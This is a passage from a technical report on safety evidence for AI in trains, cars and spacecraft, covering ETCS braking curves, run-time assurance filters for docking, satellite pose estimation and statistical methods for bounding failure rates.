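Only the last step, which ERA calls the "parachute", has to guarantee safety. It works even if the driver ignores everything before it, so the safety case does not depend on whether drivers notice a warning. The earlier steps give the driver a chance to brake smoothly, so they mainly reduce unnecessary emergency stops. The same division applies when a computer drives. ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)* specifies that the automatic train operation system controls traction and braking but does not command the emergency brake.

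### How uncertainty becomes distance

The train in the example has a nominal emergency deceleration of about 1.2 to 1.3 m/s², which would stop it from 160 km/h in roughly 800 metres. ETCS applies the emergency brake at 1,529 metres. The extra distance allows for the 3.5 seconds the brakes take to build up, an error of about 3% in the measured speed, the downhill slope, and the possibility that the brakes are weak or the rails are wet.

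For the brakes, ETCS multiplies the nominal deceleration by two correction factors:

guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × K_wet

K_dry allows for variation in braking on dry rails, and K_wet for the loss of grip on wet ones. With illustrative values of 0.7 and 0.9, a nominal deceleration of 1.3 m/s² becomes a guaranteed 0.82 m/s². The railway calculates K_dry by simulating many emergency stops with random variations in the brakes, and obtains K_wet from track tests. In ERA's example, the train has a one in 100 million chance of braking less strongly on dry rails than K_dry allows. If the line's operator considers the rails less slippery than in the standard test, it can reduce the correction for wet rails.

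The system acts earlier when it has less detailed information about a train. ERA repeats the calculation for the same train using only its overall braking performance as a percentage, instead of a detailed profile of its brakes. The indication then comes 357 metres earlier, at 2,464 metres instead of 2,107, which can increase the gap between trains.

Other engineers can check all of this. ERA's *Braking curves* offers a public tool that calculates the distances as the on-board computer would. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling company AŽD, reports that ETCS can intervene unnecessarily even when a train is braking steadily and will stop 30 metres before its target. It traces the problem to two overly restrictive assumptions. AŽD's engineers could find and explain the fault because every step from measured speed to brake command follows a known equation.

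### Why a confidence score is different

No law of physics connects a neural network's confidence score to the presence of a person, as one connects a train's speed and deceleration to its stopping distance. A similar rule that used the score instead of speed might sound a warning when the obstacle score reaches 0.4, slow the train at 0.6 and stop it at 0.8, but these thresholds would have no such physical basis.

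Engineers can try to establish by testing how a detection's score relates to the chance that the obstacle is real. Suppose that 60% of detections with a score of 0.6 are real obstacles in daylight. At dusk the share might be 30%, and engineers could not tell this from the score. The speed measurement in ETCS also has errors, but the specification limits them and the calculation allows for the worst case. A network has no comparable limit on how wrong its score can be in conditions its developers did not test.

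Missed obstacles are a more basic problem because they may leave this rule, like the switch described earlier, with nothing to act on. ETCS avoids this problem because trackside equipment supplies the stopping point, whereas an obstacle detector has to find it.

A train could still use the verifiable half of the method by matching its speed to its detection range, as in the earlier fog example. With a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and brakes that take 3.5 seconds to build up, a train can stop within 240 metres from about 58 km/h, and within 600 metres from about 96 km/h. Engineers could check the braking calculation as they do for ETCS, but they would also have to measure the range at which the detector finds people in each kind of weather and light, and show that the train can detect when that range has fallen.

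## Evidence from spacecraft: simulation, ground hardware and few flights

A railway's safety rule can end with the train stopped, because a stopped train is safe on almost any track. Satellites cannot stop in this way. Two satellites flying close together both circle the Earth at more than seven kilometres per second, and a small difference between their orbits moves them apart or together. If a satellite in low Earth orbit comes to rest relative to another satellite 100 metres below it, it will be almost four kilometres behind after one orbit, or about 100 minutes. From other starting points, this drift can end in a collision.

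A safe state in space is therefore an orbit or an attitude (the direction in which a spacecraft points). In a parking orbit, a spacecraft circles its target without using fuel. The satellite in the example would only need to move backwards at about 0.2 m/s to loop around the other satellite instead of drifting away. In sun-safe mode, a spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth and waits for instructions.

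There is also much less experience to learn from. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes two early attempts at automatic close approach, which are far too few to estimate an accident rate. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with its target satellite after a series of faults. In 2007, Orbital Express captured and refuelled a client satellite.

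Human operators don't provide a routine baseline either. They plan most manoeuvres far in advance, and signal delays and short contact times make it hard to steer a satellite by hand in the last metres. The research satellite InnoCube, for example, is in contact with its ground station for at most 12 minutes per pass. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap": engineers give AI few chances to fly because it hasn't been tested enough for them to trust it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations and laboratories.

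### Four safety filters on one docking approach

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, compared four run-time assurance filters in simulation. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches a passive target in a circular orbit and must slow down as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 m/s + 0.0041 × distance

With the distance in metres, this allows 4.3 m/s at one kilometre, 0.6 m/s at 100 metres and 0.2 m/s at contact. The factor 0.0041 per second is four times the target's orbital rate in radians per second. A second constraint caps the speed along each axis at 10 m/s. On a straight approach along one axis, this cap is the stricter limit beyond about 2.4 kilometres.

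A spacecraft within these limits can always stay within them, unlike the car two feet from a wall. To stay under the falling speed limit, a spacecraft moving at 10 m/s must decelerate at about 0.04 m/s², and the thrusters can provide twice that. Dunlap and colleagues prove that the thrusters are also strong enough when orbital effects are included.

In every simulation, the spacecraft started 9.85 km from the target, moving at 0.87 m/s. All four filters supervised the same aggressive conventional controller, which steered toward the target without accounting for the limits and broke them when no filter was active.

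Each filter is either a switch or an optimisation filter. It checks safety either explicitly, using a safe set defined in advance, or implicitly, by simulating the backup manoeuvre, in this case five seconds ahead.

| Filter | Behaviour in the simulation | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Held the spacecraft at the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit optimisation | Began to correct early and never touched the limit | 3.25 |
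| Implicit switching | Chattered between the main and backup controllers | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimisation | Looked the same as explicit optimisation | 13.33 |

All four kept the spacecraft safe. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations. Simulating a backup manoeuvre makes the switch 11 times slower and the optimisation filter four times slower. If a system has to simulate one anyway, optimisation takes only 18% longer than switching, and in this test it also avoided the chattering.

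Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters wherever engineers can define the safe set, which is harder for more complicated spacecraft and constraints. They recommend switches for computers with little capacity, and optimisation filters for real operations if the computer is fast enough.

The choice of backup may partly explain the chattering. The explicit switch had a simple backup that held the spacecraft at the limit, while the implicit switch had one that steered it towards a parking orbit. To compare only the two kinds of monitoring, a test would have to give both switches the same backup.

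The study tells us more about how much computation the filters need than about how safe they are. It shows only one trajectory per filter, and the filters always had the spacecraft's exact position and velocity. A neural network might also issue commands that the study's conventional controller never would. The study did not measure docking success, duration or fuel use, so a filter that prevented the spacecraft from ever arriving would have counted as safe. The implicit filters also predict only five seconds ahead, which is short for a spacecraft that needs two minutes to stop from 10 m/s.

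### Plans A to D

Dunlap and colleagues place these filters within a four-stage plan:

| Plan | What controls the spacecraft | When it takes over | When it gives control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The main controller, which can be an AI | In normal operation | Does not apply |
| B | One of the four filters, which corrects or replaces individual commands | A command would break a constraint | As soon as the main controller's commands are safe |
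| C | A backup controller that steers to a parking orbit | Plan B is not enough, a fault undermines it, or an operator wants to pause | When a set condition holds |
| D | A last resort, such as sun-safe mode | The spacecraft is at risk of complete loss | When a set condition holds |

Plan B is graduated and can make many small corrections, while Plans C and D are binary and latched, like the F-16's ground collision avoidance system.

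The simulations tested only Plan B. The implicit filters used the Plan C controller to predict backup manoeuvres, but the spacecraft never latched onto it, and the simulations did not include Plan D. The study therefore provides no evidence on when to move from one plan to the next.

Sun-safe mode protects the spacecraft's power supply and radio contact but does not change its path, so a spacecraft that enters this mode while drifting towards its target can still hit it. Plan D is therefore safe near another satellite only if the spacecraft was already on a path that would miss.

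### When the filter takes over a neural network's task

Later studies used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results. In their ablation study, Hamilton and colleagues trained some docking networks without a filter but with a penalty for breaking constraints. When tested without a filter, these networks docked in 79.6% of runs and broke a constraint in an average of 1.3 out of about 740 steps. With an implicit optimisation filter switched on, they docked in only 3.4% of runs.

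The filter intervened at every step, so it was effectively performing a task it was not designed to complete. Networks trained with the filter did no better, docking in 2.9% of runs. The 2021 study's measures would not have revealed such a failure.

### Inspection and attitude control

A spacecraft usually has to inspect another from all sides before repairing it. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulated five inspectors around one target. The inspectors had to keep apart, slow down near the target and avoid pointing their sensors at the Sun. They also had to stay on paths that would avoid a collision for 500 seconds if their thrusters failed, which addresses the weakness of sun-safe mode for at least that long.

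One central filter for all five spacecraft met every constraint in 2,000 runs with random starting conditions. With a separate filter on each spacecraft, 181 runs (9%) from the same starting conditions failed. Every failure involved the rule that an inspector must not face the Sun when it turns to look at another inspector. Each separate filter relied on both spacecraft being able to accelerate fully to avoid this, but had no information about when another constraint was limiting its neighbour's acceleration. Without the rule, the separate filters also succeeded in all 2,000 runs.

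The simulation assumed reliable communication between all five spacecraft, which a central filter needs. The main controller also issued no commands in these runs, so the results show that the filters can handle many starting conditions, but not that they can correct thousands of different bad commands.

The optimisation filter cannot enforce a fuel limit, because it needs fuel to enforce the other constraints. Dunlap and colleagues therefore added a latched switch that steers the spacecraft to a parking orbit before it exceeds its fuel budget. The switch, an example of Plan C, worked in a single simulated run of almost two hours.

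McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, applied an optimisation filter to a satellite's attitude. The filter had to keep a sensor pointed away from the Sun, the antenna pointed towards the Earth and the battery charged, while limiting the satellite's temperature and rotation. It succeeded in 98.32% of 5,000 simulations, which again ran without commands from a main controller.

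These constraints can conflict, so the filter could relax the antenna rule when it could not satisfy all of them. This is sensible because a satellite needs ground contact only at certain times. However, the success rate does not count violations of the antenna rule, and the simulations had exact measurements and no disturbances.

More worryingly, if the filter could not find a solution, it sent the main controller's original command to the spacecraft. If the main controller were a neural network, this would give the AI full authority just when its safety filter had failed. Practical filters usually keep a backup controller for this case.

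### STARS: tests on drones and space computers

Both studies were part of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In the STARS design, a neural network proposes thrust and rotation commands, a filter enforces up to 14 constraints, and an operator supervises from the ground. The operator can rank the constraints, change their values or turn them off, and can override the AI with scripted commands.

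The programme developed this system for a hypothetical mission. In their 2025 overview, Hobbs and colleagues leave testing how well the interface works for experienced operators to later research. They also report a mathematical proof that a spacecraft controlled by one small docking network would always reach its target if it started within a limited region, and would never arrive too fast. The proof covers only docking in two dimensions, and current methods do not extend to much more complicated systems.

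In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested the networks and the filter on small drones, which flew inside a cage to imitate spacecraft. In simulation, the four networks they selected had completed between 40% and 93% of their inspections. In most of the drone tests, 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory represented one metre in space.

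In one test, a conventional controller steered directly at the target, and the filter had to keep the spacecraft at least 10 metres away. This limit is the sum of the two spacecraft's assumed radii, so crossing it would mean a collision. When the filter used the simulated position, the simulated spacecraft stayed outside the limit. When the filter used the drone's measured position, the spacecraft crossed the limit and then hovered around it, although the filter did prevent it from heading straight for the target's centre.

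Noisy measurements also made a neural network's thrust commands chatter, and the drone strayed towards the wall until the laboratory's own safety filter intervened. The STARS overview reports that the AI stayed on task in these tests while adhering to safety constraints. The detailed results are less favourable but more useful, because they show that the filter needs a margin for measurement errors.

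A filter must also run fast enough on a computer that can survive in space. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed the inspection networks and several filters on three commercial computers and one radiation-tolerant one. They estimate that the task requires at most ten commands per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. The network and filter together took the following times on the radiation-tolerant computer:

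| Optimisation filter | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.15 ms | 2 ms |
| Implicit | 0.5 to 5.6 ms | 10 ms |
| Discrete-time | 3.7 to 12.8 ms | 60,000 ms, when the test cut it off |

The discrete-time filter predicts the state at the next step instead of a rate of change. This suits systems that update slowly, but it can make the optimisation much harder to solve. If the calculation took one minute, a spacecraft 60 metres from its target, moving at the inspection speed limit of 0.32 m/s, would travel 19 metres before it finished. Dunlap and colleagues recommend the explicit filter instead.

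On the commercial computers, the explicit filter alone typically took 3 to 7 milliseconds, but one calculation took 148 milliseconds, well over the time available. These measurements do not match the STARS overview, which reports longest times well below 2 milliseconds for most filter configurations on both kinds of computer.

### Learned attitude control in orbit

In 2025, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled a real satellite's attitude for the first time. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained the network entirely in simulation, then uploaded it to InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from two German universities. Once a second, the network commanded three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by changing their own spin. An earlier project, HOPAS, had planned a similar test on a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite, but its AI never ran in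 orbit.

According to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), the network turned the InnoCube satellite to within one degree of the goal on every axis in all seven trials, while the conventional controller used as a baseline did so in three of seven. If the two were equally good and the trials independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

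The conventional controller was also a weak baseline. InnoCube's engineers had not tuned it for high performance because the satellite's most demanding original task required pointing only to within 17 degrees. A better-tuned controller might have met the one-degree criterion too. The flight is therefore stronger evidence that a network trained in simulation can work in orbit than that it outperforms conventional control.

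InnoCube has a binary rule called the Safety Cage, which immediately turns the AI off and leaves the satellite idle if telemetry exceeds preset limits. This is a reasonable fallback when the AI controls only attitude, because a satellite that points the wrong way for a few minutes usually loses only some power or radio contact. During docking, this fallback would have the same weakness as sun-safe mode.

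Hobbs and colleagues took another learned attitude controller, based on STARS research, from simulation to orbit. Their 2026 framework adds real components in stages:

1. The AI controls a simple simulated spacecraft, then a more detailed one.
2. It runs on the flight processor, still connected to a simulator.
3. It works with real sensors and actuators.
4. Robots such as drones or air-bearing platforms physically imitate the spacecraft's motion.
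5. The AI controls a spacecraft in orbit.

At every stage, the AI's commands affect the data it receives next, unlike in tests that replay recordings. The researchers have not yet injected faults during the hardware stage, so it is still unknown how the controller would respond to a failing sensor or wheel.

### From synthetic images to real ones

Neither of these learned controllers had to locate another spacecraft. The simulated filters were given the target's exact position, and the drone laboratory measured positions with a motion-capture system. A spacecraft approaching an unprepared satellite has to estimate the target's pose from its own sensors, as in the SAFEXPLAIN demonstrator.

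A network needs thousands of images with known poses to learn this, and such images from orbit are scarce. Researchers therefore train mostly on computer-generated images. Kisantal, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge*, describe a competition run by Stanford University and ESA that tested networks on synthetic images and on photographs of a model satellite in a laboratory. The error score adds the position error, as a fraction of the distance, to the orientation error in radians:

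| Team | Error on synthetic images | Error on laboratory photographs |
|---|---|---|
| University of Adelaide (first place) | 0.009 | 0.38 |
| EPFL (second place) | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The winning network's error was about 40 times as high on the photographs as on synthetic images. If all of that error were in the orientation, the estimate would be off by 22 degrees. The second-placed network was much more accurate than the winner on the photographs, so a ranking based on synthetic images could lead an engineer to choose the wrong network. Laboratory photographs are also only a substitute for images from orbit.

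How much a pose error matters depends on the constraint. Under the docking speed limit from the 2021 study, overestimating the distance by 10 metres would allow the spacecraft to fly only 0.04 m/s faster. The same error would cancel the entire 10-metre separation limit from the drone tests. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but they need to know how large the errors get in real lighting conditions.

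Some spacecraft have approached objects that were not designed to be approached. In 2024, ADRAS-J, a satellite from the Japanese company Astroscale, used cameras and other sensors to come within about 15 metres of a discarded rocket stage. During an earlier attempt to fly around the stage, the collision avoidance system aborted the manoeuvre and moved the satellite to a safe distance. This is good evidence that automatic retreat can work as a fallback in orbit, but it gives no error rate for neural networks that estimate pose. Hobbs and colleagues leave methods for verifying perception to future work, so a learned docking system would need further tests of its camera and pose network before the five stages could support a claim about the whole spacecraft.

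## What a few case studies can establish

Much of the evidence on safety-critical AI architectures comes from case studies of a single system, such as AIKO's docking demonstrator or the driverless train in the Netherlands. How much a case study can establish depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a good demonstration contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The design can be built | One working system on the target computer | All of it |
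| It handles these faults | A complete log of the injected faults and the responses | All of it |
| It handles this class of faults | A random sample from a clearly defined class | An upper limit on the miss rate, if the team drew the faults at random |
| It is safe enough to operate | Accident and failure rates in real conditions, within a safety case | A small part |
| It is safer than an alternative | Results for both systems under the same conditions | Half of the comparison |
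| It carries over to another sector | Tests with the other sector's hazards and safe states | Evidence about software and interfaces |

SAFEXPLAIN's partners have shown that their design can be built for all three sectors, and AIKO reports that the spacecraft version detected the faults injected in its live demonstration. The other four claims are about either a rival system or situations that nobody has tested yet, so a successful run is not enough to establish them.

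### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a share p of independent trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well above about 30 trials, and the table gives exact values:

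| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

AIKO does not give the number of faults it injected. If there were three, its diagnostics could still miss most faults of the same kind, and if there were 300, they could still miss one in a hundred. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 trials if the diagnostics miss no faults, and 473 if they miss one.

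Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that "95% confidence" here means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free run this long would happen at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the assessor knew before the test.

The same arithmetic applies to hours. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists a target of about one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D in cars and for SIL 4 in IEC 61508. The one in a billion hours quoted earlier is the strict end of the SIL 4 range. Showing a rate below one in 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one train would need about 34,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 trains would need about 34 years.

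Safety functions that a system uses only occasionally have more manageable targets. For these, IEC 61508 counts failures per use, and Lohn gives a range from one in ten at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Showing that a function meets the strictest target would take about 30,000 failure-free trials, which is feasible in a realistic enough simulator.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. A detector that processes ten images a second on a sunny road makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, but the hour is much closer to one trial than to 36,000. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates the lowest confidence an assessor could justify in a monitor as its record of failure-free decisions grows. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, this confidence first rises and then falls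 towards zero. A very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy enough for even a poor monitor to avoid failing.

### Why injected faults are not a sample of operation

Even if a system detects all 300 faults injected in a test, this does not show that it will miss at most 1% of faults in service, because engineers choose which faults to inject, how strong they are and when they occur. In service, faults arise from weather, wear and traffic in proportions the engineers may not know.

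Suppose a team injects 300 faults, a mix of noise, delayed frames and memory errors, and the monitor detects them all. In service, 30% of the dangerous disturbances are caused by low sun, which the team did not test, and the monitor misses half of these. It therefore misses at least 15% of all dangerous disturbances, although the upper limit estimated from the test was 1%. The monitor can also do worse in the test than on the road if the team injects mostly faults that are barely strong enough to cause harm.

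The miss rate is also only one of two numbers that determine the risk:

dangerous failures per hour = faults per hour × share of faults missed

If a serious disturbance occurs once every 100 hours and the monitor misses 1% of them, the system fails dangerously about once every 10,000 hours. With the same monitor, reaching one failure in 100 million hours would require disturbances to occur no more than once every million hours. Fault injection cannot measure how often faults occur, so the team needs service records or shadow-mode logs to estimate that rate.

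A team can still make a sound claim about a class of faults. It could define the class as "any camera delay between 0.1 and 2 seconds, starting at any point in these 50 routes" and test 300 cases drawn at random. If the monitor catches them all, the miss rate for that class is below about 1% at 95% confidence. To turn this into an operational rate, the team would have to draw the cases in the proportions found in service. Salako and Muhammad define operating conditions narrowly. In their example, one set of data covers signalled urban intersections in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 m/s, with one version of the software, and decisions made in the next speed band belong to a different set.

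### How many miles a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), written for the US research institute RAND, contains the best-known calculations of this kind. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

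This is the most favourable case, because real cars will eventually be involved in a fatal crash. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a fleet has to record (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million test miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that cars were safe before developers sold them.

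Waymo's fleet has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than 200 times Google's total. That is ample for comparing its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but it does not settle how the death rates compare. The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's calculation requires that there be no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries.

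The miles also came from operating the service, so they could not inform the decision to start it. Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a car is "safe enough" before it releases each configuration, and says that its crash statistics don't determine this. A company can limit the risk while it has little evidence by expanding in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation of a small fleet justifies a limited further period of operation or a larger fleet.

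The numbers for trains and spacecraft are far smaller. Even if all 49 driverless runs between Hengelo and Enschede were free of accidents, the accident rate could be as high as 6% per run.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the car as a black box, although developers check a car's design before putting it on the road. Zhao and colleagues include what those checks show by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that statement.

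In the main example, the design goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet this goal. The method assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the cars are only just worse than human drivers, because this is the hardest possibility to rule out.

An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Cars that are only as good as human drivers have about an even chance of driving 64 million miles without a death, while cars that meet the goal would almost certainly do so. Every 64 million miles without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds that the cars meet the goal. This assessor needs slightly more than one doubling, or 69 million miles, to reach 95% confidence. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence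 has odds of 1 to 9 and needs more than seven doublings, or 476 million miles.

Depending on its strength, earlier evidence can thus put the required mileage 200 million miles below RAND's figure or 200 million above it. Monitors and fallbacks help most by providing such evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong initial confidence could come from safety subsystems simple enough for engineers to verify conventionally. They would base the confidence figure on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. Architectures built around neural networks have only a short history of this kind. A few successful demonstrations may justify some initial confidence, but it is hard to see how they could justify 90%.

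### From one city to the next

A record from one place is weaker evidence about another. Zhao and colleagues extend their example to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, just enough to support the claim there. The number of further miles it needs in city B depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous:

| Confidence that city B is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed in city B |
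|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the car needs more miles in city B than it needed in city A, where it started with no driving record. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence in the design in city A, and the example replaces this in city B with the weaker assumption that B is probably no worse than A. If confidence in that assumption were 10% or less, the method could not guarantee any confidence in city B, however long the car drove.

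Developers can instead measure safety again in a new city. Waymo at first left Atlanta out of its city comparisons because its cars had driven too little there. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it reported 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than the human benchmark. Both differences are statistically significant. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so the Atlanta data alone are not yet enough to confirm the reduction in the worst crashes.

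Recording results separately for each situation makes it easier to judge whether they will hold elsewhere. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with strong wind, and keeps a separate failure rate for each. In an invented example, a detector misses 45 of 9,000 people in clear weather (0.5%) and 100 of 1,000 in heavy rain (10%), for a pooled miss rate of 1.45%. In a region where 40% of encounters happen in heavy rain, the same detector would miss 4.3%, which an assessor could not have predicted from the pooled rate alone.

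### Does success in three sectors show that a design is general?

Results from very different conditions usually support a general claim better than the same number of results from similar conditions. SAFEXPLAIN's choice of a car, a train and a spacecraft therefore strengthens its evidence somewhat. If the same middleware can pass images, health checks and alarms between programs in all three, its interfaces are probably not tailored to one vehicle. A fourth team, perhaps one building a ship or a crane, could reasonably expect to reuse them.

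The argument is much weaker for safety, because the sectors differ in exactly the features that determine whether a response is safe:

| | Car | Train | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hazard | A missed pedestrian, or needless braking in traffic | A person or tree on the track | Collision with the satellite it approaches |
| Safe state | Standstill away from traffic | Standstill almost anywhere | A parking orbit |
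| Difficult conditions for the camera | Low sun, rain, dirt | Small objects hundreds of metres away | Black space or the bright Earth behind the target |
| Time to stop in the earlier examples | 3.3 s from 20 m/s | 20 s from 20 m/s | About 2 minutes from 10 m/s |

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after five bad images in a row, which takes half a second. In that time, a spacecraft approaching at 10 centimetres per second moves 5 centimetres. The car from the earlier fog example moves 10 metres but has less than 7 to spare, so it hits the person. The monitor takes the same time in both cases, so its success in the spacecraft doesn't show that it is fast enough for the car.

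The SAFEXPLAIN cases share middleware, a type of computer, a set of safety patterns and a consortium. Repeated use is good evidence about the shared parts, since the middleware has now run in three applications. But a weakness in the common approach could escape notice in all three, because designers who work together may overlook the same hazard, choose similar faults to test and write diagnostics only for the faults they have thought of.

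Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach has a serious flaw, and that an independent case study would expose such a flaw half the time. After three studies that find no serious flaw, the chance that one exists falls to 11%. If the studies have the same limitations, so that either all three would expose the flaw or none would, the chance falls only to 33%.

Lohn notes that engineers can meet the safety grade ASIL D with two redundant components developed to the lower grade ASIL B, but only if they are properly independent. No such rule applies to case studies, so readers have to check for themselves what the cases share. A different team applying the SAFEXPLAIN design to its own vehicle, with faults chosen by a third party, would add more evidence than another demonstrator from the same partners.

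### What one case can settle

A small number of cases matters less when one of them contradicts a claim. One logged failure disproves the claim that a system reaches a safe state after every camera fault. In the drone tests of the spacecraft filter, one test with measured positions was enough to show that the filter needs an extra margin. A team can learn more from such tests by looking for the conditions in which its claim is most likely to fail, such as a frozen camera in fog.

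A few cases can also test an explanation of why a design works. Suppose engineers believe that a monitor catches noisy images because it measures how far they are from the training images. They could predict the noise level at which the monitor will start to raise alarms, and that it will do so before the network starts to miss people. If the prediction holds at ten noise levels in the car and again in the train, they have good reason to expect the same in similar systems. If the alarms start at the wrong level, the explanation is wrong, even if the monitor caught every fault. Such a test doesn't measure the accident rate, but it helps engineers judge which changes to the system would make the old results irrelevant.

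Several pieces of evidence can also support a safety case together when none would be enough alone. They might include a proof that the fallback works, 300 detected faults, a record of shadow driving and an inspector's review. Herd and colleagues note that industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for an entire system. Safety cases instead use numbers for some components and qualitative reasoning for the rest. It is hard to decide how much confidence the combination deserves, especially when the pieces of evidence depend on one another.

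### Putting a number on confidence

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide the assessment of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, the formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 represents the lack of knowledge at the start, and its influence shrinks as evidence accumulates. The formulas give the following results for two of the examples above and for a detector of traffic cones that Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use:

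| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successful case studies | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 300 detected faults out of 300 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2,334 cones found and 106 missed | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The three case studies count as three pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If they have so much in common that they amount to one, belief falls to 0.33 and uncertainty rises to 0.67. The formulas cannot show whether cases are independent, so the assessor has to decide how many independent cases there are.

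The cone detector's belief of 0.956 is essentially the share of cones it found, though it could easily be mistaken for strong support for a safety claim. If the requirement were to miss no more than 1% of cones, the same data would be strong evidence that the detector fails it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also add some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data, a step that again relies on judgement.

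The main contribution of Herd, Heinemann and colleagues is a way to update these values while the system operates. In a driving simulator, a monitor examines ten images at a time and records a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in an image. Simply adding the new counts can raise belief even when there are violations. If a claim rests on three successes and the next ten images include two violations, the total is 11 successes and 2 failures, and belief rises from 0.60 to 0.73. They therefore move part of the belief to disbelief whenever violations occur, so that confidence drops at once and recovers slowly.

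This is a sensible way to trigger an investigation or a restriction. But the penalty deliberately departs from the usual rules for updating probabilities, so the result is not the probability that the system is safe. The method also assumes that successive groups of images are independent, which is doubtful when the same badly placed cone stays in view. Researchers are still studying how to combine such values across a large argument, judging by the titles of *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) and *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026).

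Salako and Muhammad use only ordinary probability and find that a single failure can damage confidence in a system far more than a simple count implies. In their example, a monitor decides whether a car may carry out a planned manoeuvre. An assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions.

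If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculation requires about ten billion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence in the original claim. If the log also records whether the mistake was a false alarm or a missed hazard, and the calculation uses this, the requirement rises to about ten trillion. One car making ten decisions a second would take about 32 years to meet the first requirement and 32,000 years to meet the second. The requirement rises because the assessor's earlier confidence may have depended on that type of error being almost impossible. If the assessor thought beforehand that one type of error might never happen, no amount of further success restores the confidence.

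These are worst-case results for an extremely strict target, and a less strict one would require far fewer decisions. They still show that an assessor who is trying to be cautious can be too optimistic just because the log omits the type of failure.

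## How to compare graduated and binary rules fairly

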